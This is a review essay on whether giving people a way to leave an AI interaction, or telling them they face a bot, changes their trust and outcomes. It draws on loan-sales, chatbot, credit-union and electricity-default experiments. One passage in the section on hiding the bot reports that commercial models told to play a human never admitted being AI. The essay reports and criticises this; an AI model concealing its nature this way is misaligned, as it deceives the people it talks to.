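# Does offering people a way out of an AI interaction change their trust and what happens to them?

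## What an exit is and how its effects can be measured

Banks, employers and clinics increasingly use AI systems for conversations that staff used to handle, and many also give people a way to avoid the AI. A bank's chat window, for example, may say "I am an AI, type AGENT for a person". Researchers study such offers because they may change how many people use the AI, how much those people trust it and whether they get what they came for. Courts and legislatures are also interested because a customer who could have left may have given something up by staying.

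### The parts of the offer

An exit is any way for a person to refuse, leave or replace an AI interaction, before it starts or partway through. Typing AGENT to request a human is an exit, and so is closing the browser window, though that is a poor one because it doesn't connect the person to an alternative.

The bank in this example is using an opt-out, because the chatbot answers every customer who does not type the word. Under an opt-in, the chatbot would answer only customers who asked for it, perhaps by clicking "Try our AI assistant" next to the phone number. The default is what happens to a customer who does nothing, which is the AI under an opt-out and no AI under an opt-in. The bank could also offer an active choice, which has no default. It would show two buttons and open no conversation until the customer pressed one.

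"I am an AI" is disclosure: it tells people that they are dealing with an AI, whether or not they can leave. If the bank's message stopped there, it would disclose without offering an exit. People easily confuse the two, as doctors have with medical consent. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), an encyclopedia entry, cites a 1982 survey of what American physicians understood by the term. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient giving permission, and only 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice. Most thought of consent as explaining things. Disclosure also doesn't reliably make people careful. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users stop noticing repeated warnings, or take them as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

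When the customer types AGENT, the bank should transfer her from the AI to a human, which is called a handoff. CIBC's *Chat up our virtual assistant around the clock* describes one Canadian bank's handoff. If the assistant cannot help, it transfers the customer to a specialist. The assistant runs all night, but specialists are available only from 7 am to midnight on weekdays and for shorter hours at weekends.

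Uptake is the share of people offered a service who use it. It can be measured for both the chatbot and the exit, so it has to be clear which is meant. Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, for example when a customer believes a chatbot that gives the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which is leaving an organisation whose quality has declined, from voice, which is complaining in the hope of improving it. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and treats asking for a human from the outset as exit and appealing against a decision as voice.

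### Trust, behaviour and whether the system deserves either

A finding that an exit "raised trust" could mean several things, depending on how trust was measured. The simplest method is to ask people, for example, how much they trust the chatbot on a scale from one to seven. Researchers can also observe what people do. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants answered trust questions and played a game with money at stake. Each received 100 points and decided how many to send to an AI. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. The number of points each participant sent was the behavioural measure of trust.

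What people say about their trust in a system often doesn't match how they use it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, point out that a person may trust a system very little and still have to rely on it. For example, a customer whose card stops working at 2 am, when no specialist is on duty, has to rely on the bank's chatbot, so the bank can't judge her opinion of it from how heavily she uses it.

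Whether a chatbot deserves trust depends on how often it is right. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI and society, finds that the field often confuses a system's trustworthiness with people's trust in it. This matters for exits because customers might trust a chatbot more once they know they can leave it, even if it is no more accurate than before. If it is usually right and people had been ignoring it, the added trust helps them. If it is often wrong, they will accept more wrong answers, so a higher trust score is a bad result. Raees and Papangelis therefore treat reliance as appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure that, a researcher has to know which answers were wrong.

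### How an exit could matter

An exit might help people who never use it, because they feel better knowing it is there. Psychologists have studied a similar effect by giving people a feeling of control over electric shocks, loud tones or upsetting pictures. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* (Buetti and Lleras, 2012) summarises evidence that people who feel in control are less anxious beforehand and will put up with more pain. The evidence conflicts on whether the unpleasant event itself affects them any less. These experiments differ greatly from a chat with a bank, but the pattern suggests that an exit might calm people as they start a conversation and do little to help if it goes badly.

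Having no exit may cause irritation, which is separate from anxiety. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* defines reactance as the motivation to restore a freedom that has been threatened or removed. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* notes that researchers measure it through anger and negative thoughts, and use it to explain why people resist technology they are forced to adopt. A customer who can't get around a chatbot may dislike it for that reason alone, however good its answers are, and an exit ought to remove that grievance. But making the AI a default with an exit might create a new one. According to *Beyond Standard Defaults*, shoppers grow suspicious of a firm when they attribute its default to profit-seeking or regulatory compliance, and a bank that makes AI its default risks the same suspicion.

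Exits also sort people by preference. Some customers prefer a machine because it is quick or will not judge them, while others want a person. If each gets what suits them, average satisfaction can rise even if neither the chatbot nor the staff improve. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The AI got better ratings than the human only from people who had said they preferred the AI.

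The most obvious benefit of an exit goes to people who leave and find something better. How much they gain depends on the help the bank provides when they leave. They gain a lot if a specialist can cancel a fraudulent payment, but almost nothing if the specialist can only read out the same help page.

These mechanisms have different observable effects. Reassurance and lower reactance should show up among customers who stay with the chatbot, even if nobody types AGENT, whereas a better alternative can only help those who type it.

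### Why stayers and leavers make a bad comparison

Comparing customers who used an exit with those who did not is a poor way to measure the exit's effect, because people who choose an option differ from people who do not. This difference is called self-selection. In an invented example, half of a bank's customers have simple problems and half have hard ones. The bank's chatbot solves 90 percent of simple problems and 30 percent of hard ones. Its staff also solve 90 percent of simple problems, but they solve 50 percent of hard ones.

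| Invented customers | Simple problems solved | Hard problems solved | All problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an exit, stayed with the AI | 360 of 400 | 60 of 200 | 420 of 600 | 70% |
| Had an exit, left for a person | 90 of 100 | 150 of 300 | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Had an exit, everyone | 450 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 660 of 1,000 | 66% |
| Had no exit, everyone | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |

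In the top two rows, customers who asked for a person did ten points worse because most of them came with hard problems. A manager looking at those rows may wrongly conclude that the exit harms them. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If confident customers with simple questions were the ones who asked for a person, the staff would look better than they are.

Comparing the bottom two rows gives the right answer if customers were randomly assigned to see the exit or not. The bank tosses a coin for each customer, shows the line about AGENT to one group only, and counts everyone in the group the coin put them in, including those who ignored the line. Apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in whether they were shown the line, so the six-point gap is the effect of the offer. If the bank surveys only customers who finish the chat, it brings self-selection back into the comparison.

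Can the bank also learn what leaving did for the people who left? It cannot observe how they would have fared with the chatbot, but it can work this out. Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, set out the method for medical trials in which researchers let a random part of the patients choose their treatment and assign the others at random. Because chance divided the patients, both parts should contain the same mix of preferences. In the bank's case, the 60 percent in the bottom row must therefore be a blend of would-be stayers, who make up 60 percent of customers and solve 70 percent of their problems, and would-be leavers, who make up the other 40 percent and solve an unknown share *x*:

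60 = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × *x*

This gives *x* = 45. The leavers would have solved 45 percent of their problems with the chatbot, and they solved 60 percent with a person. Leaving therefore raised their success rate by 15 percentage points, although the naive comparison showed a 10-point loss.

The calculation assumes that the offer changes nothing for people who stay, which is often doubtful for exits. The assumption may be safe enough when the outcome is whether the bank solves a problem. It probably isn't for satisfaction or trust, because reassurance and lower reactance are effects on people who stay, and the calculation would wrongly attribute them to leaving. For those outcomes, the effect of the offer on the whole group is the more reliable measure.

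People also stay for different reasons, so staying is weak evidence of approval. In one medical trial that Walter and colleagues discuss, 69 percent of the patients who could choose had no preference. When a bank makes a chatbot the default, customers with no preference stay with it, as do those who like it and those who never noticed the exit.

The bank needs four groups to separate the effects of disclosure, the exit and the quality of the alternative, because a single coin toss creates only two. The first group chats with no notice, and the second sees only "I am an AI". The third and fourth see the full line, which also offers a specialist, but the third can reach the specialist immediately while the fourth waits half an hour. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of disclosure. Comparing the second and third measures the effect of adding an exit to a good alternative, and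 comparing the third and fourth shows how much of that effect depends on the specialist being available quickly. Few experiments include all these groups, so it matters which ones a study compared.

### Respect for choice and protection from claims

The line in the chat window has two different justifications, which correspond to two senses of medical consent that Beauchamp and Faden distinguish. In the first sense, a person consents when she intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her. In the second, she gives whatever approval an institution's rules count as valid. A person can consent in either sense without consenting in the other. A minor may understand and agree to a treatment but have no legal power to consent to it, and an adult may sign a valid form without understanding it.

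The exit can be read as respecting the customer's autonomy, because it lets her decide whether a machine should handle her affairs. It can also be read as liability cover, which is the use of a disclosure, consent or opt-out as a defence against legal claims. The bank keeps a record that it displayed the line and that she carried on, which it can produce if she later complains that she did not know she was talking to an AI.

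Both readings can be true of the same offer. A bank may offer an exit on its lawyers' advice and still staff it well, which gives the customer a usable choice. Or it may sincerely want to give customers a choice but leave them in a queue for an hour. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) is concerned with an appearance of choice that hides a loss of real agency. How the exit works is a better guide than the motive to whether this has happened.

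### Four questions for every case

An exit can reassure people only if they know about it. If the right to speak to a human appears only in the terms of service, it does nothing for a customer who never reads them. Similarly, *Sense of control buffers against stress* notes that having control matters only if the person perceives it. When people haven't noticed an exit, low uptake is weak evidence of low demand.

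Using an exit may mean waiting, losing a place in a queue or having to start again. WTOP's *Bank Chatbots are ‘Fast but Stupid’* (2025) describes bank staff who ask customers to repeat everything they have just told the chatbot, which can leave people feeling they might as well have phoned in the first place.

An exit may lead to a person who can fix the problem, a person who can't, or another menu. Jennifer White of the research firm JD Power (2026) said that limited options for reaching help often trap bank customers in "frustrating self-service loops".

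The Biden White House's *human alternatives consideration and fallback*, part of its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called for clear notice of the right to opt out, a timely human alternative without unreasonable burden, and no disadvantage for people who use it. American Banker's *What the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights means* pointed out that the blueprint was neither law nor enforceable.

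Exits also differ in the legal effect of not using them. The blueprint deals with people who opt out, whereas an exit offered to limit liability affects those who stay. Staying may have no legal effect, or it may count as agreement to a recording, acceptance of terms, or evidence that the customer knew the risk. Customers can seldom tell from the chat window which of these applies.

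## Telling customers that the caller is a bot, without offering a way out

Several studies, some with real customers, have compared people who are told only that they are dealing with an AI with people who are told nothing. The largest effect was in a lender's sales calls, where disclosure cut purchases by about 80 percent.

### The loan calls

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of an online lender in Asia. Leeuwis describes the set-up in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* The customers had high credit scores and had paid 11 of the 12 monthly instalments on a loan. The lender rang to sell them a renewal, with a 24-hour promotional offer. Its voice bot had learned from recordings from its call centre, and 97 percent of customers did not notice that it was a machine.

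The experiment took place before companies used large language models for phone calls. The calls were tightly structured, and the bot had to handle only one kind of conversation, so the experiment is an outdated guide to what a machine caller can do.

Each customer got one of six callers at random. Two were human, one from the bottom fifth of the lender's sales staff and one from the top fifth. The other four were versions of the same bot. One never disclosed that it was a bot, one disclosed it before the conversation, one at the end of the conversation, and one after the customer had decided about the loan.

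The bot that never told customers it was a bot sold as well as the top staff and four times as well as the bottom staff. Telling them at the start of the call cut its purchase rate by 79.7 percent, to somewhat below that of the bottom staff.

Hang-ups explain part of the fall in sales. More than 56 percent of customers hung up after the disclosure, and the purchase rate includes their calls. If those customers were no more likely to buy than the rest, hang-ups alone would have cut sales by about 56 percent. Sales fell by 80 percent, so the customers who stayed on the line must also have bought less, at a little under half the usual rate.

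Customers' opinions of the bot may explain why disclosure reduced sales. Those who knew it was a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was making the same sales call. Disclosure had a smaller effect on people who had used AI before. *Machines vs. Humans* concludes that customers were reacting to a belief about machines, since the bot was objectively competent. But the paper measured competence by sales. The 80 percent fall in uptake hurt the lender, but the experiment did not test whether renewing the loan was good for the borrower. Some people who hung up on a credit offer with a 24-hour deadline may have been better off.

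The bot sold almost as well as the lender's top staff when it told customers it was a bot only after they had decided, too late for them to act on it. It sold less when it told them at the end of the conversation.

### Disclosure after success and after failure

*Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2021) reports two online experiments that measured trust by asking participants about it directly. Participants imagined moving house and having to transfer their electricity contract. They read screenshots of a chat with "Leon", and half of them learned at the end that Leon was a chatbot.

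In the first experiment, with 201 people, Leon always solved the problem. Some participants had read that a failure would put them on a much more expensive tariff. Telling these participants that Leon was a bot lowered their trust from 6.56 to 6.10 on a seven-point scale, but it made almost no difference to the others' trust (6.33 against 6.26). The participants with more at stake also rated Leon as less competent and less well-meaning when told it was a bot, but their rating of its integrity did not fall significantly.

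In the second experiment, with 197 people, Leon failed half the time. Failure reduced trust far more than any disclosure did. When nobody mentioned a bot, trust fell from 6.28 to 3.55. Among participants who learned after the failure that Leon was a chatbot, trust was 4.06. They thought it just as incompetent as the others did, but rated its integrity and goodwill about 0.8 points higher. Mozafari and colleagues think that people look for a cause when something goes wrong, and that learning they were talking to a bot gives them one. They recommend an automatic message that reveals the bot whenever it cannot solve a problem, as an inexpensive form of apology.

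The apology helps the company more than the customer. It raised people's trust in the chatbot, and with it their stated intention to stay with the supplier, but their contract still had the old address. A transfer to a member of staff would have been more useful to them, but the experiment did not include one.

The evidence that disclosure has different effects in these situations is also weaker than the averages suggest. The test of whether its effect differed between high and low stakes gave a p-value of 0.085, and the equivalent test for failure against success gave 0.104, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants who received no disclosure also tended to suspect they were talking to a chatbot. On a scale from 1 (chatbot) to 7 (human), their average answer was 3.02 in the first experiment and 2.68 in the second. The experiments therefore compared a confirmed bot with a suspected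 one, which may understate the effect of disclosure on people who are sure they are talking to a person.

### Jobseekers matched by an AI

Disclosure can put people off even when they will never talk to the AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. About a quarter fewer took part when told that an AI had matched them to the job than when told that a human had or when not told who or what had matched them.

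*Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same experiment, with 4,534 students on a US university's job platform. Each student received an email recommending a short paid project. The email attributed the recommendation to an algorithm, to the employer or to nobody. Both attributions were true, because employers had picked keywords and software had searched LinkedIn profiles for those keywords. Overall, 8.2 percent of students clicked the job link. Mentioning AI lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points, and mentioning the employer made no difference.

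One explanation for the drop in clicks is that students dislike machines. Another is that an algorithm can invite thousands of people at no cost, so students who learn that one is involved may expect more competition and decide not to bother. The full experiment partly fits the second explanation, because responses varied with what jobseekers could expect about the competition, the quality of the match and the information behind it. These patterns were strongest among people with technical backgrounds, who know more about AI. In the earlier version, clicks fell more among students without a technical background (4.8 points, compared with 1.5 for those with one), but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

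The distinction affects how long the penalty will last. An aversion to machines may fade as people get used to them. But a jobseeker who correctly infers that many others got the same email has no reason to change her mind, and the disclosure was useful to her.

### Whether the penalty survives with newer systems

The penalty still appears in recent studies, but its size varies widely. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform whose voice bot called 11,000 drivers. Disclosure at the start of the call made drivers about 11 percent less likely to respond. The researchers also gave the bot interjections and filler words, which raised responses by over 5.6 percent and the intention to accept an order by over 10 percent. The improvement held even when the bot disclosed that it was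 a bot.

Better technology may not explain why the loss was 11 percent here and 80 percent for the lender. The journal's manuscript number shows that the paper was submitted in 2022, so the bot is older than today's models. The dispatcher was also offering drivers work, whereas the lender was selling credit, and people put up with more from a caller who has something they need. The filler words are somewhat suspect too, because they made drivers more willing to give the bot information without making it any better at finding them loads.

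In *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) had 3,514 people in Europe read the script of a phone call about an unpaid invoice, in which the caller was either a human or an AI assistant. They found no loss of trust with the AI: trust in the information averaged 4.23 out of 5 in both groups. Readers found the human slightly fairer and more empathetic, and the AI more efficient. They also felt less judged by the AI (2.09 against 2.40), which may matter to someone in debt. However, participants took no real call and did not need any experience of debt collection. The human script also included a longer wait, which could explain the difference in efficiency. Two of the three researchers work for a debt-collection company.

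Labels on written work have similarly mixed effects. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed their own use of AI were trusted less. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), this happened whether or not participants already suspected AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that the loss was smaller among people who think well of AI. These experiments concern people who used AI as a tool, which differs from a call with a bot. For news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a one-line disclosure did no harm, while a detailed one lowered trust in lifestyle stories. *How to Disclose?* (2026) cites work in which people kept trusting a cloned voice after learning it was a clone.

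The recent studies support the view that the effect of disclosure depends on the task better than the view that it is shrinking. None of them repeats the 2019 design with a current voice model. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) describes a registered experiment that comes closer. A phone agent built on a large language model arranges appointments for a technology company, and some customers hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI is calling. The experiment will test how to word the disclosure, but not how disclosure itself affects customers.

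### The argument for hiding the bot

Some readers of the loan experiment concluded that if the bot is as good as the best staff and customers leave only because of a prejudice, disclosure makes everybody worse off. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Luo argued that bots spare customers hassle and can make products cheaper by saving on labour. Leeuwis advises companies to disclose only after the customer has decided. Mozafari and colleagues find that hiding the bot is better for keeping customers, except after a failure, although they doubt that it is defensible in the long run.

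The argument assumes that the bot is as good as a person, which is true only for some calls. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found that AI callers were substantially less effective than humans at getting late borrowers to repay. Having humans take over six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later payments.

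More than half of the customers ended the call after learning that the caller was a bot. Even if the bot is as good as a person, that is strong evidence that the information mattered to their decision. If a customer is wrong about who is selling her a loan, her consent also falls short, in one respect, of Beauchamp and Faden's fuller sense of the term. She may be wrong to care, but the company can try to persuade her. A company that tells her only after the sale avoids having to do so, because her view can no longer affect the decision.

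Concealment is also risky for the company. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which customers felt fooled when a supposed human turned out to be a chatbot. Customers cannot rely on asking, either. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that three commercial models instructed to play a human never disclosed that they were AI. Laws in California and the European Union now limit how far a company can hide a bot, regardless of the effect on sales.

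### When hanging up is the only way out

None of the disclosure experiments above tested telling people about the bot and also offering them a person. They varied what people knew, and anyone who wanted to avoid the AI had to give up what was on offer. A borrower who wanted the renewal but not the bot had to hang up, as some job applicants do when an AI interviewer calls, and a student who distrusted the algorithm had to pass up the job.

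This makes the refusals hard to interpret. Some of the 56 percent who hung up may have wanted a human caller, while others may have feared a scam or welcomed an excuse to end a sales call. Offering to transfer them to a person would have separated these groups, since only the first had much reason to accept. The lender had the staff to do this, because its best sellers were making the same calls in another arm of the experiment. But those sellers were calling customers in general, so their results don't show how they would have done with people who had just refused a bot.

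Nor can these experiments show whether an exit would have reassured the customers who stayed on the line and bought less.

The closest test concerns chat services in which staff step in when the bot cannot answer. Gnewuch and colleagues ran a field experiment and an online experiment in which some customers learned that humans were working behind the chatbot. Those customers wrote as they would to a person, because they wanted to make a good impression on whoever might be reading. The bot could handle fewer of their requests automatically, so more went to the staff, even though customers had no button to ask for a human.

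## Loan applicants who were given a person's phone number

A US credit union, a lender owned by its customers, tested offering applicants a person to talk to, which the sales calls did not do. It already sent automated text messages to some online loan applicants. Kinch and Buell report in *Mitigating the Negative Effects of Customer Anxiety* (2025) that when the credit union added a loan officer's phone number to the messages, the share of approved applicants who took their loan rose from 64 to 80 percent. Few applicants contacted the officer. The service was ordinary software, so the result applies to AI only by analogy, but it is unusually direct evidence that a way out can affect people who never use it.

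### The credit union's messages

Michelle Kinch, who published early versions of this work under the name Shell, used to work at the investment firm Fidelity on tools that let customers manage their own portfolios. According to *Forging a Human Path in Operations*, a Tuck School of Business profile of her, customers would start a task online, then phone a representative and stay on the line until they had finished. When markets were volatile, customers clogged the phone lines asking for information they could easily have found on the website, and Kinch wondered what they wanted from a person.

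The credit union was launching its online application system and wanted more approved applicants to go through with their loans. Kinch writes in *When Self-Service Backfires* that she and Buell randomly assigned over 300 applicants to three groups. One group heard nothing until the credit union had decided. Another received text messages about the progress of the application, signed with the loan officer's name. The third group received the same messages with one more sentence, quoted in Toister Solutions' *The Unexpected Way to Improve Self-Service*: "Feel free to contact me at 555-5555 with any questions."

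The 64 and 80 percent are the rates for the two groups that received messages, according to Kinch, quoted in Smart Customer Service's *Anxious Customers Prefer Human Customer Service, HBR Research Finds*. The difference is 16 percentage points, which Kinch and Buell express as a 24 percent increase in uptake. The messages differed only in the invitation, so the comparison isolates its effect.

The gain over sending no messages was smaller, because applicants who got messages without a number were slightly less likely to take their loans than applicants who got no messages. CU Times' *Technology anxiety when automation isn't a good thing* (2019), a trade report on a talk by Kinch, mentions a 12 percent increase but doesn't say which group it was measured against. If it was measured against applicants who got no messages, about 70 percent of them took their loans.

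In a follow-up study, Kinch and Buell found that progress reports made people more anxious by reminding them that someone was evaluating them. Anxiety could explain why the reports would put people off, but the drop in the loan experiment was small enough to be chance. It is safer to conclude that the reports did no good by themselves.

### What the unused number did

Few applicants called, which limits how much the calls can explain. CU Times reports only that a small percentage of applicants contacted the loan officer. Suppose 5 in 100 did. Even if all five had been about to drop the loan and the officer changed their minds, the calls would account for 5 of the 16 points. The other 11 would have to come from people who never called.

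The calculation from the medical trials assumes that an offer affects only those who take it up, and here it gives an impossible result. Suppose again that 5 percent called, and that 80 percent of those who didn't call took their loans. Then 64 = 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × *x*, where *x* is the percentage of callers who would have taken the loan without being given the number. Solving this gives *x* = −240. The phone number must have affected people who didn't call, unless the gain was largely chance.

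The phone number may have reassured applicants, but there are other explanations. A text message about a loan can look like a scam, and a phone number gives the recipient something to check. The extra sentence also makes an automated message sound more like a letter from a person. All of these would raise uptake without many calls, and the loan experiment can't separate their effects. Kinch and Buell used laboratory studies to test whether anxiety was involved.

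### The retirement simulation

Participants used a mock retirement-planning website to divide a hypothetical $100,000 between stocks, bonds and cash. They adjusted their portfolios over a series of rounds as the results came in, and could win real money if they did better than other participants. In one study of 150 adults, some participants experienced the normal ups and downs of US market history. The researchers made the others anxious by giving them a higher chance of drawing returns from the market's worst years.

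Every few rounds, participants rated their anxiety and their satisfaction with their latest decision. Those in the bad markets reported twice as much anxiety as the others and were less satisfied with their choices. They also trusted the company behind the website less, although it had no control over the market. This happened even when their decisions had made money while the stock market fell.

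Bad returns can make people unhappy directly, as well as by making them anxious. To separate the two, another study gave everyone identical returns but showed some participants a stressful film clip beforehand. Those participants were also less satisfied with their decisions and trusted the platform less. Kinch concludes that anxiety from any source can damage a customer's opinion of a service.

The researchers then gave participants in good and bad markets either a page of frequently asked questions, the same page with the option to chat with an expert, or the same page with the option to chat with another investor. In bad markets, participants who could chat with an expert were 20 percent more satisfied with their choices than those who had only the page. Only 16 percent of those with access to the expert used it. If only they had benefited, their satisfaction would have had to more than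 double to raise the average that much.

The chat option did not make people less anxious. Smart Customer Service quotes Kinch as saying that participants in bad markets "were still anxious", but those who could chat were as satisfied with their choices, and trusted the firm as much, as people in normal markets. In the experiments on control over shocks and loud tones, by contrast, people who felt in control were calmer before the shock or tone. People in the simulation seem to have felt just as worried but stopped treating the worry as a sign that they had chosen badly. Doubt about their own choices had lowered their trust in the company, so their trust recovered too.

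Kinch and Buell wanted to know whether anxious people want advice or just human contact. According to Kinch's accounts of the study, another investor helped anxious participants as much as an expert did. Another investor has no special knowledge to offer, so this result suggests that anxious people want contact.

In good markets, however, the offer could backfire. According to CU Times, people liked having access to an expert, but the option to chat with another investor greatly reduced their satisfaction. Kinch suggested that it made contented people think about others whose portfolios were probably doing better. The prize for beating other participants may have encouraged that comparison. Offering a way out can therefore make people who don't need it less satisfied, depending partly on whom it connects them to.

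### Why the source of the anxiety mattered

Offering the same chats to people whose anxiety came from the film clip did not restore their satisfaction or trust. Kinch's explanation is that human contact helps only when the anxiety is "inherently linked to the service itself".

This may depend on whether the person at the other end could do anything about the worry. An investor who is losing money can imagine asking an expert whether to sell, and knowing that she could ask may be enough for her to stand by her decision. Someone made tense by a film has nothing to ask an investment expert, and may not even realise that the film is why she feels unsure of her choices.

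The loan applicants fit the first description, because the credit union was judging them and the officer on the phone was handling their applications. Many other customers do not. A person who contacts her bank while worried about a sick relative may trust the bank less because of that worry, and a button for reaching bank staff would probably not help. A bank that tests the button on both kinds of customers might find a small average effect even if the button matters a great deal to some of them.

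The evidence for this condition is weaker than the evidence that the offer works at all. It rests on the offer having no effect on one group, and an experiment can miss an effect because it has too few participants or because the film clip's influence was wearing off. Shell's doctoral dissertation, *Emotion-Sourced Variation in Service Operations* (2020), supports the other half of the argument, that anxiety makes people less satisfied with their choices whether or not the anxiety is related to the decision.

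### How far the loan result can be trusted

The experiment had just over 300 applicants in three groups, so its estimate of a 16-point gain is imprecise. If the groups were equal and the credit union approved everyone, each group would have about 100 people, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 28 points. If the credit union approved only 60 people in each group, the interval would run from about zero to 32. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the phone number helped, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the size of the gain.

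Counting only approved applicants could also bias the result, because the credit union sent the messages before it decided whom to approve. Some applicants may have used the number to fix a weak application, or withdrawn because the updates made them nervous. The approved applicants in the two groups might then differ, and some of the gain could come from self-selection. Counting closed loans as a share of everyone who applied would avoid this.

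The study also covered only one lender, whose members may have trusted it more than people trust a large bank. The offer was better than most because it appeared in the message instead of on a help page, and it led to a named officer who knew the case. Kinch and Buell did not test a number that led to a call centre or a long wait. Because so few people call, a company could get most of the benefit from a badly staffed phone line, at least until customers found out, but the applicants who did call would be poorly served.

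Offering a phone number also doesn't guarantee that few people will call. Kinch and Buell argue that companies can improve customers' experience without losing the savings from automation. But the Fidelity customers who inspired the research called in large numbers when they were most anxious. In a simulation, each participant faces a separate market crash and an expert has few people to talk to, whereas in a real crash many customers call on the same day. According to CU Times, financial services customers who use self-service tend to use staffed channels more, and patients with online health portals make more calls about complex matters.

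### The same offer with an AI

Customers using the loan application and the investing website filled in forms, read messages and moved money between funds. They did not have a conversation with either system, but some coverage presented the research as a study of AI. PropertyCasualty360's *Chatbots can up anxiety in already fraught situations* (2019) reported that, according to the Harvard paper, anxious people can become more anxious when a chatbot replies instead of a human.

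The result could be different with a conversational AI. More people may want to use the exit, since many are reluctant to start with a chatbot at all. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) found that chatbots resolve fewer requests than staff do, which is part of the reason. The offer would then cost more than it did for the credit union.

Extra trust is also riskier with an AI. The company behind the retirement website had done nothing to lose participants' trust, so restoring it did no harm. But when an AI gives a customer bad advice about a loan, her unease may be the only thing that would make her check the advice, and having a phone number could ease that worry even if she never calls.

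Surveys suggest that people want the same offer from AI services. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87 percent called it essential that companies using generative AI for customer service provide a way to reach a human. Customer Experience Dive reports a survey of 3,000 consumers by Five9, which sells software for contact centres. In that survey, 55 percent said they trust AI when there is a clear option to contact a human, compared with about a quarter when there isn't. The gap is consistent with the idea that the option reassures people, but asking them about AI with and without it practically encourages them to prefer having it, and their answers can't show what they would do in a real chat.

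An experiment with a large European savings bank comes closer to real behaviour. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customers benefit when a human helps produce AI investment advice, which is a different question from whether they benefit from being able to call someone. None of this work repeats the credit union's comparison with an AI agent. A lender could do so by adding an officer's phone number to its AI assistant's messages for a random half of applicants. It would also need to plant some errors in the assistant's answers, to see whether the number made people less likely to catch them.

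### More loans for the lender

The credit union wanted to close more loans, and giving applicants a phone number achieved that. Whether it helped borrowers depends on why more than a third of the approved applicants who got only the updates did not take their loans.

Some applicants may have become anxious about a loan that suited them. This is plausible because anxious participants in the simulation doubted even decisions that matched their goals. Having a phone number to call may have kept these applicants from mistakenly giving up the loan.

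Others may have found a cheaper loan. In *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World*, Günsberg and Kuhnen (2026) studied 750,000 loan offers on online marketplaces and found that the terms offered to the same applicant vary so much that shopping around is highly valuable. An applicant who feels reassured by a friendly officer and stops looking could pay more.

Taking out a loan can also go badly. Di Maggio and Yao found that people who borrowed from online lenders were more likely to default than similar people who borrowed from traditional institutions. The online borrowers' credit became cheaper only briefly, because their debts grew faster within a few months. Credit unions are among the traditional institutions, so this finding doesn't count against them, but it shows why the number of closed loans is a poor measure of borrowers' welfare. A better test would compare the credit union's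 interest rates with what its applicants could have got elsewhere, and check a year later who was keeping up with the payments.

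## Default enrolment, and reminders that one is free to refuse

When the credit union added one sentence to its text messages, more applicants took their loans, although few used the phone number it gave them. Two lines of research outside AI test equally small changes, one in what happens to people who do nothing and the other in whether people are told they may refuse.

### Electricity prices in Sacramento

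Between 2011 and 2013, the municipal electricity utility in Sacramento, California, tested two new summer price plans meant to reduce use on hot late afternoons, when electricity costs far more to supply. The daily-peak plan charged 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 pm every weekday. The critical-peak plan charged 75 cents during the same hours, but on only 12 days each summer and with at least a day's notice. Customers on the standard plan paid 9 to 18 cents at any hour, slightly more than the new plans charged off-peak.

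*Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analysed an experiment in which a utility randomly assigned households to groups. It invited some households to opt in to a new plan, and told others that it would move them to the plan unless they opted out. A control group stayed on the standard plan and heard nothing. The opt-in and opt-out brochures were almost the same, and households could switch by phone, text or email.

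The electricity figures in the table are cuts in hourly use, in kilowatt-hours, between 4 and 7 pm on the 12 critical days. An average household would otherwise have used about 2.5 kilowatt-hours an hour.

| | Critical-peak plan | Daily-peak plan |
|---|---|---|
| Joined under the opt-in | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| On the plan at the start under the opt-out | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| Still on it after two summers under the opt-out | 89.4% | 92.6% |
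| Cut in use by households that signed up | 0.658 | 0.480 |
| Cut in use by households that stayed only because they did nothing | 0.242 | 0.051 |
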